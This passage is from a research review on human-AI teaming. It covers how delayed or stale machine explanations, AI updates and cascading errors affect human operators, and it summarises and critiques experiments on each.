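People can partly adapt to a constant delay. In *Effects of prolonged exposure to feedback delay on the qualitative subjective experience*, van Dam and Stephens (2018) had 15 people in virtual reality follow a moving ball with a hand-controlled cursor. The participants did six 20-second trials without added delay, then 21 with 200 milliseconds of added cursor delay, and then six more without it.

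Tracking got much worse as soon as the delay began. It improved over the next seven minutes of tracking but levelled off well short of the original performance. Participants' sense of controlling the cursor followed the same course. Some of the improvement may have been ordinary practice, since no comparison group did as many trials without the delay.

On the first trial after the delay ended, participants stayed further from the ball than they had before the delay began. Practice doesn't easily explain this. The effect was small and soon faded, but it suggests that participants had adjusted to the delay and briefly kept compensating for it after it ended. An operator who has adapted to one delay could make the same kind of error when a radio link gets faster.

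The conditions made it easier to adapt. A row of smaller balls showed where the target would be up to a second later, and some participants said they had followed one of these balls instead of the target. But in the mouse experiment the lag changed after every 14 attempts, so part of the measured performance loss may come from participants having so little time to get used to each lag.

### When late feedback prevents learning

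Adapting to a delay is different from learning from delayed feedback. An operator builds a mental model partly by making a judgement and finding out whether it was right, and for some kinds of judgement that feedback has to come quickly for the operator to learn from it.

*A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014) reviews experiments in which people sorted striped patterns into two categories and received a message after each choice saying whether they were correct. In some experiments, a simple rule separated the categories, such as "wide stripes are A". People learned these categories equally well with feedback delays of up to 10 seconds.

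In some tasks, the right answer depended on combining the width and angle of stripes in a way that is hard to put into words. Accuracy rose with practice when feedback came after half a second, but one experiment with four blocks of 80 trials found no sign of learning when the delay was 2.5 seconds or more. Many participants used simple rules instead, which did better than guessing but could not reach the best score.

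The size of the effect depends on what people see during the delay and what the feedback includes. In these experiments, a similar pattern filled the screen during the delay to keep people from holding the original in mind. With a pattern that looked different, the loss of accuracy fell from about 20% to 10%. Giving people the correct category after a mistake, instead of only the word "incorrect", also reduced the harm. In another experiment, people learned slightly better with a delay of half a second than with no delay or a full second.

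Valentin and colleagues attribute this to brain chemistry. In their model, seeing the pattern leaves certain connections between brain cells open to change for a few seconds, and the signal produced by correct feedback strengthens them only if it arrives during that time. Their simulations reproduce the results, but the researchers set one of the model's timings so that a half-second delay would work best, so the match at that delay is not independent evidence.

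If the same holds for operators, late feedback would harm some parts of their mental models more than others. An operator could still learn that a robot turns back at blocked doorways, because a person can state and remember that rule. But if the outcome appeared several seconds later, the operator might find it much harder to learn to recognize from a combination of small movements that a robot is about to get stuck. This is a prediction, since nobody in these experiments was supervising a machine.

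### From delayed pictures to stale explanations

None of these experiments measured error propagation. The mouse experiment found a higher error rate, but the pointer returned to the same starting position before every attempt, so a miss did not physically affect the next attempt. The categorization studies report accuracy averaged over blocks of trials, which hides the order of the errors. Black measured time in seconds and counted waits, and Cardinaels and colleagues measured time in seconds and counted pauses. The virtual-reality study measured the cursor's average distance from the ball and how far it lagged behind.

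The stock-management tasks come closest to showing error propagation, because each decision affects the stock available for the next, so a bad order can cause problems for several rounds. But repeated mistakes could also share a cause, such as a misunderstanding that lasts the whole game, and a poor overall result doesn't show whether one mistake led to another or they had a common cause.

The results apply most directly to an operator who steers a robot by delayed video. It is less certain that they apply to explanations. In the pointing and remote-control experiments, people could see the delay every time they moved, because the picture responded late. An explanation such as "clearing the east corridor" looks the same whether it is two seconds or two minutes old, and an operator who isn't steering the robot makes no movement that would reveal its age.

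## Experiments in which a machine explains itself during the task

In another, smaller group of experiments, people worked alongside a machine that told them what it was doing during the task. None of these experiments measured how old a message was when somebody used it. One came closest to testing stale explanations because it showed messages for several seconds at a time, while the agent could change its plan ten times a second.

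### Announcing a plan that can change ten times a second

Fernandes and Sardinha used Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and a software agent make onion soup in a shared kitchen. Both players can carry onions and dishes, fill pots and serve soup. The kitchen had a counter in the middle, so the players could get in each other's way walking around it or save time by passing things across it.

The agent consists of a manager, which picks one of twelve subtasks such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "serve soup", and a worker, which controls the movements. The manager picks again at every step of the game, which ran at ten steps a second. It reacts to the current state of the kitchen and doesn't plan beyond the present subtask. The system can therefore report what the agent is doing now, but it has no record of why the agent dropped its last subtask and no plan for the next one.

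At first, the system showed the manager's choice at every step. Eight graduate students who tried this version couldn't follow the messages, let alone act on them, because the choice often flickered even while the agent was steadily doing one job. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited messages to four situations, or triggers:

- the person is standing where the agent wants to go, or close to its path
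- the agent takes on a subtask that the soup depends on, such as adding the last onion
- the agent has walked a set distance since its last message
- the agent has switched to a new subtask

The system waited at least six seconds after each message before sending another. In the text version, each message stayed on the screen for four seconds. Events in the kitchen triggered the messages, whether or not the person had time to read them.

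These limits made the messages readable but also let them go stale. Suppose the agent announces that it is fetching a dish and switches to fetching an onion one second later. The switch would normally trigger a message, but the six-second pause blocks it. The old message stays up for another three seconds. The participant gets no newer one for at least five seconds, so the lack of a new message doesn't mean that the plan is unchanged.

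Nobody knows how often this happened, because the experiment didn't measure the age of the messages. The manager makes 40 choices in four seconds, but they could all be the same choice. The survival formula would give a message a 67% chance of still being true when it left the screen if subtasks lasted ten seconds on average, and a 14% chance if they lasted two.

The 38 participants each played four 80-second sessions. One group got no explanations, one read explanations, and one heard the same words in a computer voice.

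| | No explanations (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Audio (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Together, the two groups with explanations averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the group without. If explanations had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 14% of the time (p = 0.136), so the result leaves open whether explanations lowered scores. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.86 standard deviations, and the observed one was 0.51.

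The groups with explanations improved about twice as fast as the group without, by 9.3 points per session against 4.6 (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people learn how the agent behaves. The groups with explanations may instead have been catching up from a lower start. If the scores are averages over all four sessions, straight lines fitted to them rise from about 100 to about 128 for the groups with explanations, and from about 118 to about 132 for the group without. The messages may have hindered people at first, or these groups may have included more people who started slowly.

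### Why spoken messages may have cost goodwill

The clearest difference was in the working-alliance bond, a questionnaire score for how bonded participants felt with the agent. It was more than a point lower with audio explanations than with text explanations or none. This difference remained significant after correcting for the thirteen scales that Fernandes and Sardinha tested. The difference between text and no explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.578).

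They hypothesize that speech makes an announcement sound like a commitment from a partner, and this agent could not keep commitments. One participant in the audio group had expected to become more synchronized with the agent, but felt that it got in the way more with each session.

However, the clearest description of a broken announcement came from the text group, from the participant who began to watch the agent's actions instead of its messages. This participant wrote that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B ...", and noticed the mismatch in the last two sessions but not the first two, although the researchers describe no change to the agent between sessions. Broken announcements therefore also occurred in the text group, whose bond scores were close to those of the group without explanations.

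Fernandes and Sardinha point out that text is easier to miss. Several people in the text group noticed the messages only in later sessions, and one noticed them only in the last. That would explain why broken announcements did more damage when spoken, but a dislike of hearing a synthetic voice during the game would explain it equally well. The voice came from each participant's own browser, so its quality varied.

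A better test would have the same voice announce the subtasks of an agent that finishes each one before choosing the next. If the bond scores recovered, the likely cause of the low scores would be that the original agent dropped subtasks it had announced, and if they stayed low, the likely cause would be the voice itself.

### Explanations from a robot that finishes what it starts

An earlier experiment used a robot of this kind, but without the voice. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021), people built a house in the game Minecraft with a robot that collected materials and made some of the tools and parts. The robot completed each action before choosing another, according to the paper's appendix.

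The researchers compared three conditions. In one, a status explanation named the robot's current action in a short phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood". In another, the screen showed a decision tree, a diagram of the rules the robot used to choose its actions, with the active branch highlighted. The third had no explanation. People could see the game from the robot's viewpoint in all three.

Participants rated their working alliance with the robot higher with the decision tree than with no explanation. This fits the idea that people mind announcements only when they are broken. The support is weak, though, because the two experiments also differed in the game, the robot's role and the form of the explanations.

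Before anyone built with the robot, Paleja and colleagues tested what people learn from its explanations. In each condition, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play and answered questions every two minutes. Explanations made no measurable difference to what people knew about the current state of the game, which they could see for themselves. Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of how the robot made decisions, but only the decision tree made them better than people without explanations at predicting what it would do next.

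An operator who acts on a message several seconds later needs this kind of prediction. The message "Chop Birch Wood" is no help once the robot has finished chopping, but someone who knows the robot's rules can work out what it will probably do next. Rules can also go out of date. This robot used a different tree of rules in each of five phases of the building work, so a person who had memorized the tree for one phase would have been wrong in the next.

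In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot under all three conditions, in random order. They had first built it alone, and their times fell into two clusters. The researchers call the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, though even the novices had at least 20 hours of experience with Minecraft.

Novices finished sooner with status explanations than with either no explanation or the decision tree. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They also took longer if the screen showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own choice of action. The researchers defined the two groups after looking at the building times, and both groups are small, so the difference between novices and experts needs to be replicated before it is used to design systems.

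Observers learned the most from the decision tree, which they could give their full attention, but it didn't help people who had to build at the same time. The experts' slowdown is hard to attribute to staleness, since a status explanation from this robot stayed true until the action was complete. Explanations can apparently slow people down even when they are correct and current.

### Before the action or after it

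*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after an action. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated self-driving car. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected things, such as changing lanes or taking a new route.

On one drive, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"). On another, the explanation came within a second after the action ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes"). A third drive had no explanations. On the fourth, the car explained what it was about to do and then asked for permission.

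People rated their trust highest when the car explained its action beforehand and didn't ask for permission. Trust was no higher with an explanation afterwards than with none. Du and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier driving studies, where explanations before an action raised trust or acceptance. In one study where the explanation came after the car asked the driver to take over, people felt they understood the system better but didn't trust it significantly more.

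A late explanation such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes" can be accurate and won't go stale, but the passenger hears it only after the car has swerved for no apparent reason, too late to prepare. Du and colleagues attribute their result to advance explanations reducing uncertainty when it matters.

Another possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that an explanation given beforehand lets passengers check a prediction. A passenger who hears that the car will stop can then feel it stop, whereas an explanation after the event offers no prediction to check. Their trust questionnaire included a question about how well people could predict the car's behavior from moment to moment, and explaining the last lane change does little to help people do that.

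The drives differed in their road events as well as in the timing of the explanations. With advance explanations, the car slowed behind an oversized vehicle, avoided a traffic jam and pulled over for the police. With late ones, it changed lanes to avoid a parked police car, did so again when a truck stopped abruptly, and took a new route around a hazard. Swerving around a truck might lower trust regardless of the explanation that follows. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but each condition kept its own events, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of the events.

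Advance explanations did the most for trust, but they also have the most time to go stale. This experiment could not reveal that risk, because the simulated car always did what it had announced. A car that changed its plan once a minute on average would fail to follow about one in nine announcements made seven seconds ahead. For an agent that changed its plan every five seconds on average, the figure would be about three in four.

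It may also matter whether a machine's answer arrives before or after people have formed their own. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in virtual reality decided whether objects seen from a drone were targets. A colored marker showed an AI system's answer either instantly, with 78% accuracy, or after roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, with 90% accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50% of the time with the instant answer and 61% with the delayed one.

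Baker and colleagues attribute this difference to timing, arguing that people follow an instant answer before they have judged for themselves. But speed and accuracy varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also describe the workload inconsistently, as constant in one passage and alternating in another. The delayed answers were not stale, because whether something was a target did not change during the one-second delay.

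### When people can already see the reason

An explanation is unlikely to help someone who already knows what it contains. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021), 60 people followed a robot through a damaged building in Minecraft and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. A researcher played the robot, using scripted phrases. The robot began on an agreed route but had to leave it when it met a blocked passage or a useful gap in a wall.

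One group received an explanation whenever the robot left its route, and a second received one only on request. A third also received explanations only on request, but its participants began training by asking the robot a question, to encourage them to ask more later. The fourth never received explanations.

The four policies had no reliable overall effect on the number of victims correctly marked, map accuracy, workload or trust. In pairwise comparisons, Chiou and colleagues found that maps were more accurate with automatic explanations than in the group trained to ask (p = 0.020), but this is weak evidence given six possible pairs and no overall effect. Their conclusion that a moderate number of explanations works best rests on correlations across participants, and a mission that is going badly might itself change how many questions people ask.

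Participants watched live video from the robot's viewpoint throughout. They could usually see the rubble that made it turn around, and Chiou and colleagues suggest that this made explanations less necessary. The video would also have protected participants from being misled by stale messages, because it showed the robot's current location. The operator in the robot example had no live video, only a map that had stopped updating.

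Leaving people to ask for explanations worked poorly. In pilot tests, most participants didn't ask for any information, so the researchers added the training. The trained group asked more questions, but the extra ones were about things like the robot's status and location, not its reasons. An operator with a stale belief would probably be even less likely to ask.

Messages told people more when they couldn't watch the robot. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people rescue victims with a virtual robot that they could see only from close by. The robot behaved the same way in every group but communicated in one of four styles:

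- silent, apart from essential requests for help
- transparent, reporting what it was doing and had found
- explaining, which added reasons
- adaptive, which gave each reason once and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes

Each participant played one version in which the work was divided and one in which they and the robot depended on each other. When the work was divided, participants with the silent robot answered 18% of questions about the robot correctly, compared with 42% to 47% for the three communicating styles. When they and the robot depended on each other, participants with the silent robot scored 56%, and only those with the explaining robot scored reliably higher, at 71%. Participants trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one.

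Even so, Verhagen and colleagues report no effect of communication style on team performance. The gains in awareness may have been too small to change performance noticeably. When the work was divided, each extra percentage point of awareness was associated with only 0.10 points of performance, so a gain of 24 to 29 points would correspond to two or three points of performance. This is a correlation, but it shows how an explanation could clearly improve awareness without visibly improving team performance.

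### Other ways an explanation can do harm

If stale explanations cause mistakes, those mistakes should occur after a plan changes and before the person finds out. None of these experiments tested for that pattern. Their overall results could have several other causes.

These experiments give little evidence that explanations increase workload. Paleja and colleagues, Du and colleagues, Verhagen and colleagues, and Chiou and colleagues all compared workload ratings with and without explanations and found no reliable difference. Fernandes and Sardinha found no reliable difference between text and audio. However, people gave these ratings after a session or drive, so the ratings could miss a brief overload when a message arrived at a bad moment.

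Distraction is more plausible, because reading a message can take a second without making the whole task feel harder. It would explain why the Minecraft experts slowed down, and why those with more on the screen slowed down more. It explains the cooking scores less well. The text group scored lowest, but several of its members didn't notice the messages for much of the experiment, and unnoticed messages can't distract anyone much. Chance or a difference between the groups is a more likely reason for the text group's low average.

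Explanations take time to read, and redundant ones offer no benefit to make up for it. The experts may have had both problems, since they could probably guess what a cooperative robot would do next and still had its explanations in front of them.

Broken promises are the problem most similar to stale messages, but they work differently. A person must notice a broken promise to resent it, and may then stop relying on the messages, as the participant in the text group did. A stale message does the most damage when the person doesn't notice it, and trust would then stay high while mistakes increased. The audio group instead had a much weaker bond and scores no worse than the text group's. If unreliable announcements were the cause, it seems more likely that people noticed them than that they were misled by them.

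### An experiment that changes only the age

None of these experiments varied only the age of an explanation. They varied whether a machine explained itself, what form the explanation took, or whether it came before or after an action, so they can't substitute for an experiment that isolates age. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

Such an experiment is difficult to design because delaying a message usually changes both when it appears and how old its information is. One solution is to show messages at fixed times. In a cooking or search game, the system would show a message every ten seconds in every condition, always in the same format. Depending on the condition, the message would name the agent's subtask at that moment, two seconds earlier, or eight seconds earlier.

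Participants would work with a steady agent, which stays on each subtask for 20 seconds on average, and a changeable one, which stays for five. If the agents switch subtasks at random times, the survival formula gives the share of messages that are still true when they appear.

| Age of message when shown | Steady agent | Changeable agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 90% | 67% |
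| 8 seconds | 67% | 20% |

The changeable agent would be harder to work with even if its messages were fresh, so each agent's results should be compared with those from its own zero-second condition. If the harm comes from false messages, messages eight seconds old from the steady agent should do about as much harm as messages two seconds old from the changeable one, because the same share of them is true. If the eight-second messages do clearly more harm, something other than their truth must matter, such as people learning that the messages lag. A condition without messages would show how old an explanation can get before it is worse than none.

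For every message, the researchers would record whether it was true, what the participant did next, and whether that action blocked or duplicated the agent's work. In separate sessions, they could test for error propagation by having the system send a correction after a participant acted on a false message, in a randomly chosen half of the cases. If participants made fewer mistakes after a correction than without one, uncorrected false beliefs must have caused some of the mistakes.

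The experiment would need more people than the cooking study had. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two separate groups 80% of the time, researchers need about 64 people in each. They would need fewer if everyone played at every explanation age, but adaptation to one delay could carry over into the next condition, as in the cursor-tracking experiment. Researchers would have to vary the order of conditions and make each one last long enough for that effect to fade.

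Some participants should be told that the messages may be old, and others, like robot A's operator, should have no reason to suspect it. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the harm comes from the old information and how much from not knowing that it is old.

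## Studies of how one error leads to the next

A high error total or a run of errors is not enough to show error propagation, because the errors may share a cause, such as a bad radio link. Differences in skill between operators can also look like propagation. Suppose half of all operators get 5% of their decisions wrong, the other half get 25% wrong, and no decision affects any other. A researcher who pools everyone's decisions will find an error rate of 22% right after an error and 14% right after a correct decision, because most of the errors come from the weaker half.

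To show propagation, a study has to compare operators who have just made an error, or who hold the false belief behind it, with similar operators in the same situation who have not made the error or do not hold the belief. It must then find that the first group is more likely to make a later error, or that the later error is more serious for them. The comparison is most convincing when researchers create the difference, either by planting a false belief in only some people or by correcting it in only some. Several experiments come close to this for beliefs, but none of the studies in this section does it for an operator's own mistakes.

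### Beliefs that outlast the system

People who work with an AI system for a while learn where it goes wrong and overrule it there. That knowledge can go out of date when a developer replaces the system, even with a better one.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people check products on a simulated assembly line for defects. An AI made recommendations, which people could follow or overrule. With practice, people learned which products the AI tended to misjudge. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. When the new AI made mistakes on products that the old one had judged correctly, the team's performance fell.

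An invented example shows how this is possible. Out of 100 products, 20 are red, and the old AI misjudges exactly those 20. The operator learns to inspect red products personally, always gets them right, and accepts the AI's verdict on the rest, so the team makes no mistakes. The new AI misjudges only 15 products, but 10 of them are blue and 5 are red. The operator still inspects only the red ones, so the team now makes 10 mistakes. The AI's accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, while the team's has fallen from 100% to 90%.

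Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it preserves what users have learned to rely on. One way to measure this is

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

In the example, the new AI gets 70 of the old AI's 80 correct cases right, so the compatibility is 0.875. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a penalty for new errors during training:

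training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

The number λ sets how heavily new errors count. A high λ keeps the new version close to the old one where the old one worked, though this may reduce overall accuracy. Retraining this way produced updates that were more compatible and still accurate. The penalty keeps the system from departing from the operator's mental model but doesn't correct that model.

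This experiment passes the test for beliefs, because a belief that used to be right led to later mistakes, but it doesn't show that one mistake caused another. The operator in the example accepts ten bad verdicts because of one outdated belief, and discovering that the first was bad would probably make the operator less likely to accept the next.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied what happens when an AI's explanations change but its recommendations don't. They asked people to judge whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each mushroom, an AI gave a verdict and highlighted the two features that had contributed most to it. The researchers chose the first 15 mushrooms to teach people three simple patterns, such as that a smooth cap and closely spaced gills meant "poisonous", and then announced an update to the AI. For the last 15, everyone saw the same verdicts, but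 the explanations shared an average of 100%, 60% or 10% of their highlighted features with those the old AI would have given, depending on the group.

People noticed the changed explanations, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often people's final answers matched the AI's. A second experiment, about whether borrowers would default on loans, had the same result. People know more about loans than mushrooms, and their stated trust and satisfaction changed with how well the new explanations fit what they already believed.

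These results are consistent with the assembly-line study. In the mushroom task, the old patterns still predicted the new AI's verdicts, so someone with an outdated idea of its reasoning would have predicted those verdicts correctly, but for the wrong reason. On the assembly line, the outdated belief was about when to overrule the AI, and acting on it led directly to mistakes. Wang and Yin's participants also received no feedback on whether their answers were right, and they knew the AI had been updated. A search robot might start handling blocked doorways differently mid-mission without notifying its operator.

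### Learning from a wrong explanation

False beliefs can also persist after people stop working with the machine. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some worked without help, some received an AI's advice alone, and others received advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. Afterwards, everyone classified buildings without the AI.

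When correct advice came with incorrect explanations, people did worse both while the AI was helping them and once they had to work without it, and the reasoning they described was flawed. Someone who checked only the advice would have found nothing wrong, and a participant who followed it would have made no mistakes at first. A false belief from the explanation could therefore cause a later error even if the participant's earlier decisions were correct.

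Spitzer and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment in which Vicente and Matute found that people inherited the error patterns of an AI that gave them wrong advice on a medical diagnosis task.

Both experiments show that wrong information persists, but neither involves stale information. The explanations of architectural style were wrong from the start. To study staleness, researchers need to teach people something true, change the system it describes, and see whether people keep acting on what they learned. The assembly-line study did this for beliefs about where an AI fails.

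A false belief can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow in 1988, and by Johnson and Seifert in 1994, people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people who remembered the correction still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Johnson and Seifert found that the effect shrank if people also learned of another possible cause.

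This passes the test for judgements because the comparison groups included people who had never read about the paint and gas. But the participants only answered questions about a story, so nothing they said could affect the fire. The report about the closet had been false from the start, whereas "clearing the east corridor" was true when robot A sent it. People may find it easier to accept that something has changed than that they were misinformed. If the effect does carry over, an operator who hears only that robot A isn't broken may still hesitate to give it work. Hearing that a blocked doorway made robot A leave the corridor would give the operator another explanation for the unsearched rooms.

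### What teams do during a failure

In a team, a false belief can also spread from one member to another, or people may stop sharing information after something goes wrong. A series of experiments with a simulated drone gives some evidence about the second possibility. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft and a photographer took pictures of targets. Each could see only part of the information they needed, and they communicated by text chat. The researchers counted how often team members volunteered and requested information.

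One of these experiments compared ten teams with a software pilot, ten with an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten with a highly trained researcher as pilot. Teams with the software pilot requested more information than they volunteered, while the all-human teams did the reverse. The teams with the software pilot also photographed targets less efficiently. The software's limited ability to communicate could explain both differences. Since the researchers assigned the type of pilot in advance, the results don't show that errors made people share less.

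A later experiment added failures at scheduled points. Each of the 22 teams had two participants and a pilot. The participants believed the pilot was an AI, but it was a researcher following a script. In each of nine 40-minute missions, the team faced one display failure and one pilot failure. In a display failure, the photographer's screen might stop showing the aircraft's status. In a pilot failure, the pilot might fly on before the photographer had taken a picture, or keep adjusting the altitude for the wrong target.

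The researchers divided the teams into three groups by overall performance. The table shows how many messages of each kind the teams sent per minute.

| | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered, low-performing teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Volunteered, medium-performing teams | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Volunteered, high-performing teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
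| Requested, low-performing teams | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Requested, medium-performing teams | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Requested, high-performing teams | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |

Every group shared more information during failures. The high-performing teams increased their sharing more when the pilot failed than when a display did, while the low-performing teams increased theirs by about the same amount in both cases. Some of the increase comes from the study's design, because teams could overcome a failure only by exchanging information. The table also can't show whether sharing made teams better. The researchers counted the number of failures a team overcame when they sorted teams into groups, so sharing and performance were bound to be related to some extent.

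These rates cover the time a team spent dealing with a failure. Propagation would show up afterwards, for example if a team that had just mishandled one target did unusually badly at the next, and the rates don't show whether this happened. As the experiment went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures. Compounding errors could have caused the decline on pilot failures, but so could the schedule, because the type of pilot failure changed from mission to mission and some types were harder than others.

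### A coffee robot in a hallway

The drone researchers decided when things went wrong. Two studies from 2026 recorded errors as they arose in ordinary use, at least in part.

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) set up a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. They programmed it to make occasional errors, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and it also made some unplanned ones. They recorded 43 errors in 39 interactions with 49 people. Fourteen interactions had no errors, twelve had one, and thirteen had two to four.

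Chance alone could explain why 13 interactions had repeated errors, so they are weak evidence that errors led to more errors. If 43 errors fell at random on 39 interactions, about 13 interactions would have none, 14 would have one and 12 would have more than one, which is very close to what happened. The comparison is rough because people who ordered several coffees gave the robot more chances to fail, which would produce more clustering, while the limit of one programmed error per coffee would produce less.

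Individual errors did propagate within the robot's routine. In one case, the robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, went through the motions of inserting it, closed the machine and brewed only hot water. The robot didn't immediately recover from 22 of the 43 errors, so each of these could have affected later steps in a similar way.

The people watching were usually aware that something had gone wrong. They reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, after 19 seconds on average, though the delay varied widely. In 14 of the 22 cases without immediate recovery, they reacted again as the consequences unfolded. These later reactions were often more specific. For example, the person who saw the capsule fall said that the machine probably couldn't brew without it. Stiber and colleagues counted any visible response as a reaction, including a smile, so a reaction doesn't mean that the person understood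 the error or could have fixed it.

In Stiber and colleagues' study, people physically helped the robot after 44% of errors. Some of this help caused new errors, because the robot couldn't recognize what people had done and the helpers didn't realize they had done it wrong. This is the clearest case in this section of one error leading a person to make another, since nobody would have helped in that way if the robot had worked. Stiber and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so we can't tell from their study how important it is.

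### Who makes errors and who catches them

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, in which one scientist and a team of AI agents measured samples with an X-ray beam. A lead agent divided the work among four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. An AI-based audit then searched all their messages for corrections and traced who had introduced each error and who first caught it.

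| | Errors introduced | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| No message found that introduced the error | 36 | – |
| Total | 392 | 392 |

The scientist's errors were mostly slips, inaccurate estimates and misreadings of status. In the third session, for instance, the scientist said no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent corrected this by pointing to files on the disk. The mistake could have been a stale belief, true earlier in the session, or an oversight. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors.

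In 146 of the 392 cases, only somebody's belief had to change. A false belief that a colleague corrects at this point can't lead to a bad decision later, so these corrections may have prevented some chains of errors. It is impossible to tell how many, because some of the beliefs would have done no harm anyway.

Other errors lasted long enough to affect the measurements. In one case, the lead agent confirmed that the configuration allowed the beam to move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, but the measurements stayed on a grid of 0.05 millimetres until the scientist noticed the pattern on a plot and a specialist agent corrected the program. The lead agent's statement was accurate about the setting but misleading about what the instrument was doing. The errors accumulated without propagating, since a single fault in the program caused all the misplaced measurements.

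Limited working memory may be one source of false beliefs. In the second session, the lead agent had less working memory than in the others, and the software condensed its record of the conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in each of the other sessions. The specialist agents caught 59% of the lead agent's errors, compared with 30% in the first session and 25% in the third. Many of their corrections were about the state of their own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the smaller memory may be responsible, but the sessions also had different scientific goals.

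These numbers can't measure propagation, because the audit started from corrections and so includes only errors that somebody caught. An error that went unnoticed and led to three more would be missing from the table, and the other three might be missing too. The audit traced each correction back to the original error but didn't trace errors forward to any others they had caused. The links it traced are also uncertain. Two other AI models checked the full history of all 392 corrections, and one accepted 84% of them and the other 79%.

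### Correcting the wrong decision

Noticing an error helps only if people can work out what caused it. An operator who sees an unsearched corridor and wrongly decides that robot A has broken down will probably try to deal with a breakdown instead of the actual cause.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people change their decisions after a poor result. Twenty-six people each played six games in which they commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's ship, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Decisions affected what was possible later in the game, and players received their final score at the end.

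The timing of the defence had a large effect on scores, and the timing of the attack had a smaller one. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even if they left their defence unchanged. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision because the feedback came late and several decisions had contributed to the result.

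The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. All players received their scores at the end, so there is no group with immediate feedback to show whether the delay mattered. Players could also watch the battle, and many would have known they were losing before it ended. Attacking later may have been a reasonable response to a loss, since it keeps more aircraft available for defence.

The analysis tracks which strategy players chose next, not whether their next score was worse. A simple comparison of scores would have been hard to interpret, because the difficulty changed from game to game and the AI advisers were poorly trained in the easiest games. If a player loses twice with the same weak defence, the weak defence explains both losses. The first loss would contribute to the second only if the player's response to it made matters worse, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment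 also concerns late results rather than stale explanations, although an operator who learns late that a message was out of date would have similar trouble working out what went wrong.

### When people recover

People often slow down after making a mistake. Psychologists have found this repeatedly in simple reaction-time tasks and call it post-error slowing. Slowing down doesn't always make the next response more accurate, and it can be harmful when information is ageing. An operator who takes ten extra seconds to think is acting on information that is ten seconds older, unless an update arrives in the meantime.

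Catching errors early can make a large difference to how many follow. Suppose that each uncaught error leads to g further errors on average, and that people catch a share c of all errors before they lead to any. The average total, including the original error, is then

total errors = 1 / (1 − g(1 − c)),

as long as g(1 − c) is below 1. If it isn't, the chain can grow without limit. With g = 0.8, one error leads to an average total of 5 if nobody catches any, 1.7 if people catch half, and 1.1 if they catch 90%.

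Repairs can go wrong too, as they sometimes did with the coffee robot. Suppose people catch 90% of errors, but each attempted repair introduces 0.2 new errors on average. Each error then leads to an average of 0.08 further errors from not being caught in time and 0.18 from bad repairs. The average total rises from 1.1 to about 1.4, and most of the further errors come from repairs. All these values are invented, and none of the studies measured g, the share of all errors that people catch in time, or the number of errors that repairs introduce.

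The recoveries researchers observed also happened under favourable conditions. The coffee robot's errors happened in full view, the drone teams could ask one another for missing information, and the X-ray agents could check statements against files and code. In the robot example, the operator has only an old map, and the decision to send robot B west doesn't look like a mistake, so the operator has no reason to slow down or make repairs.

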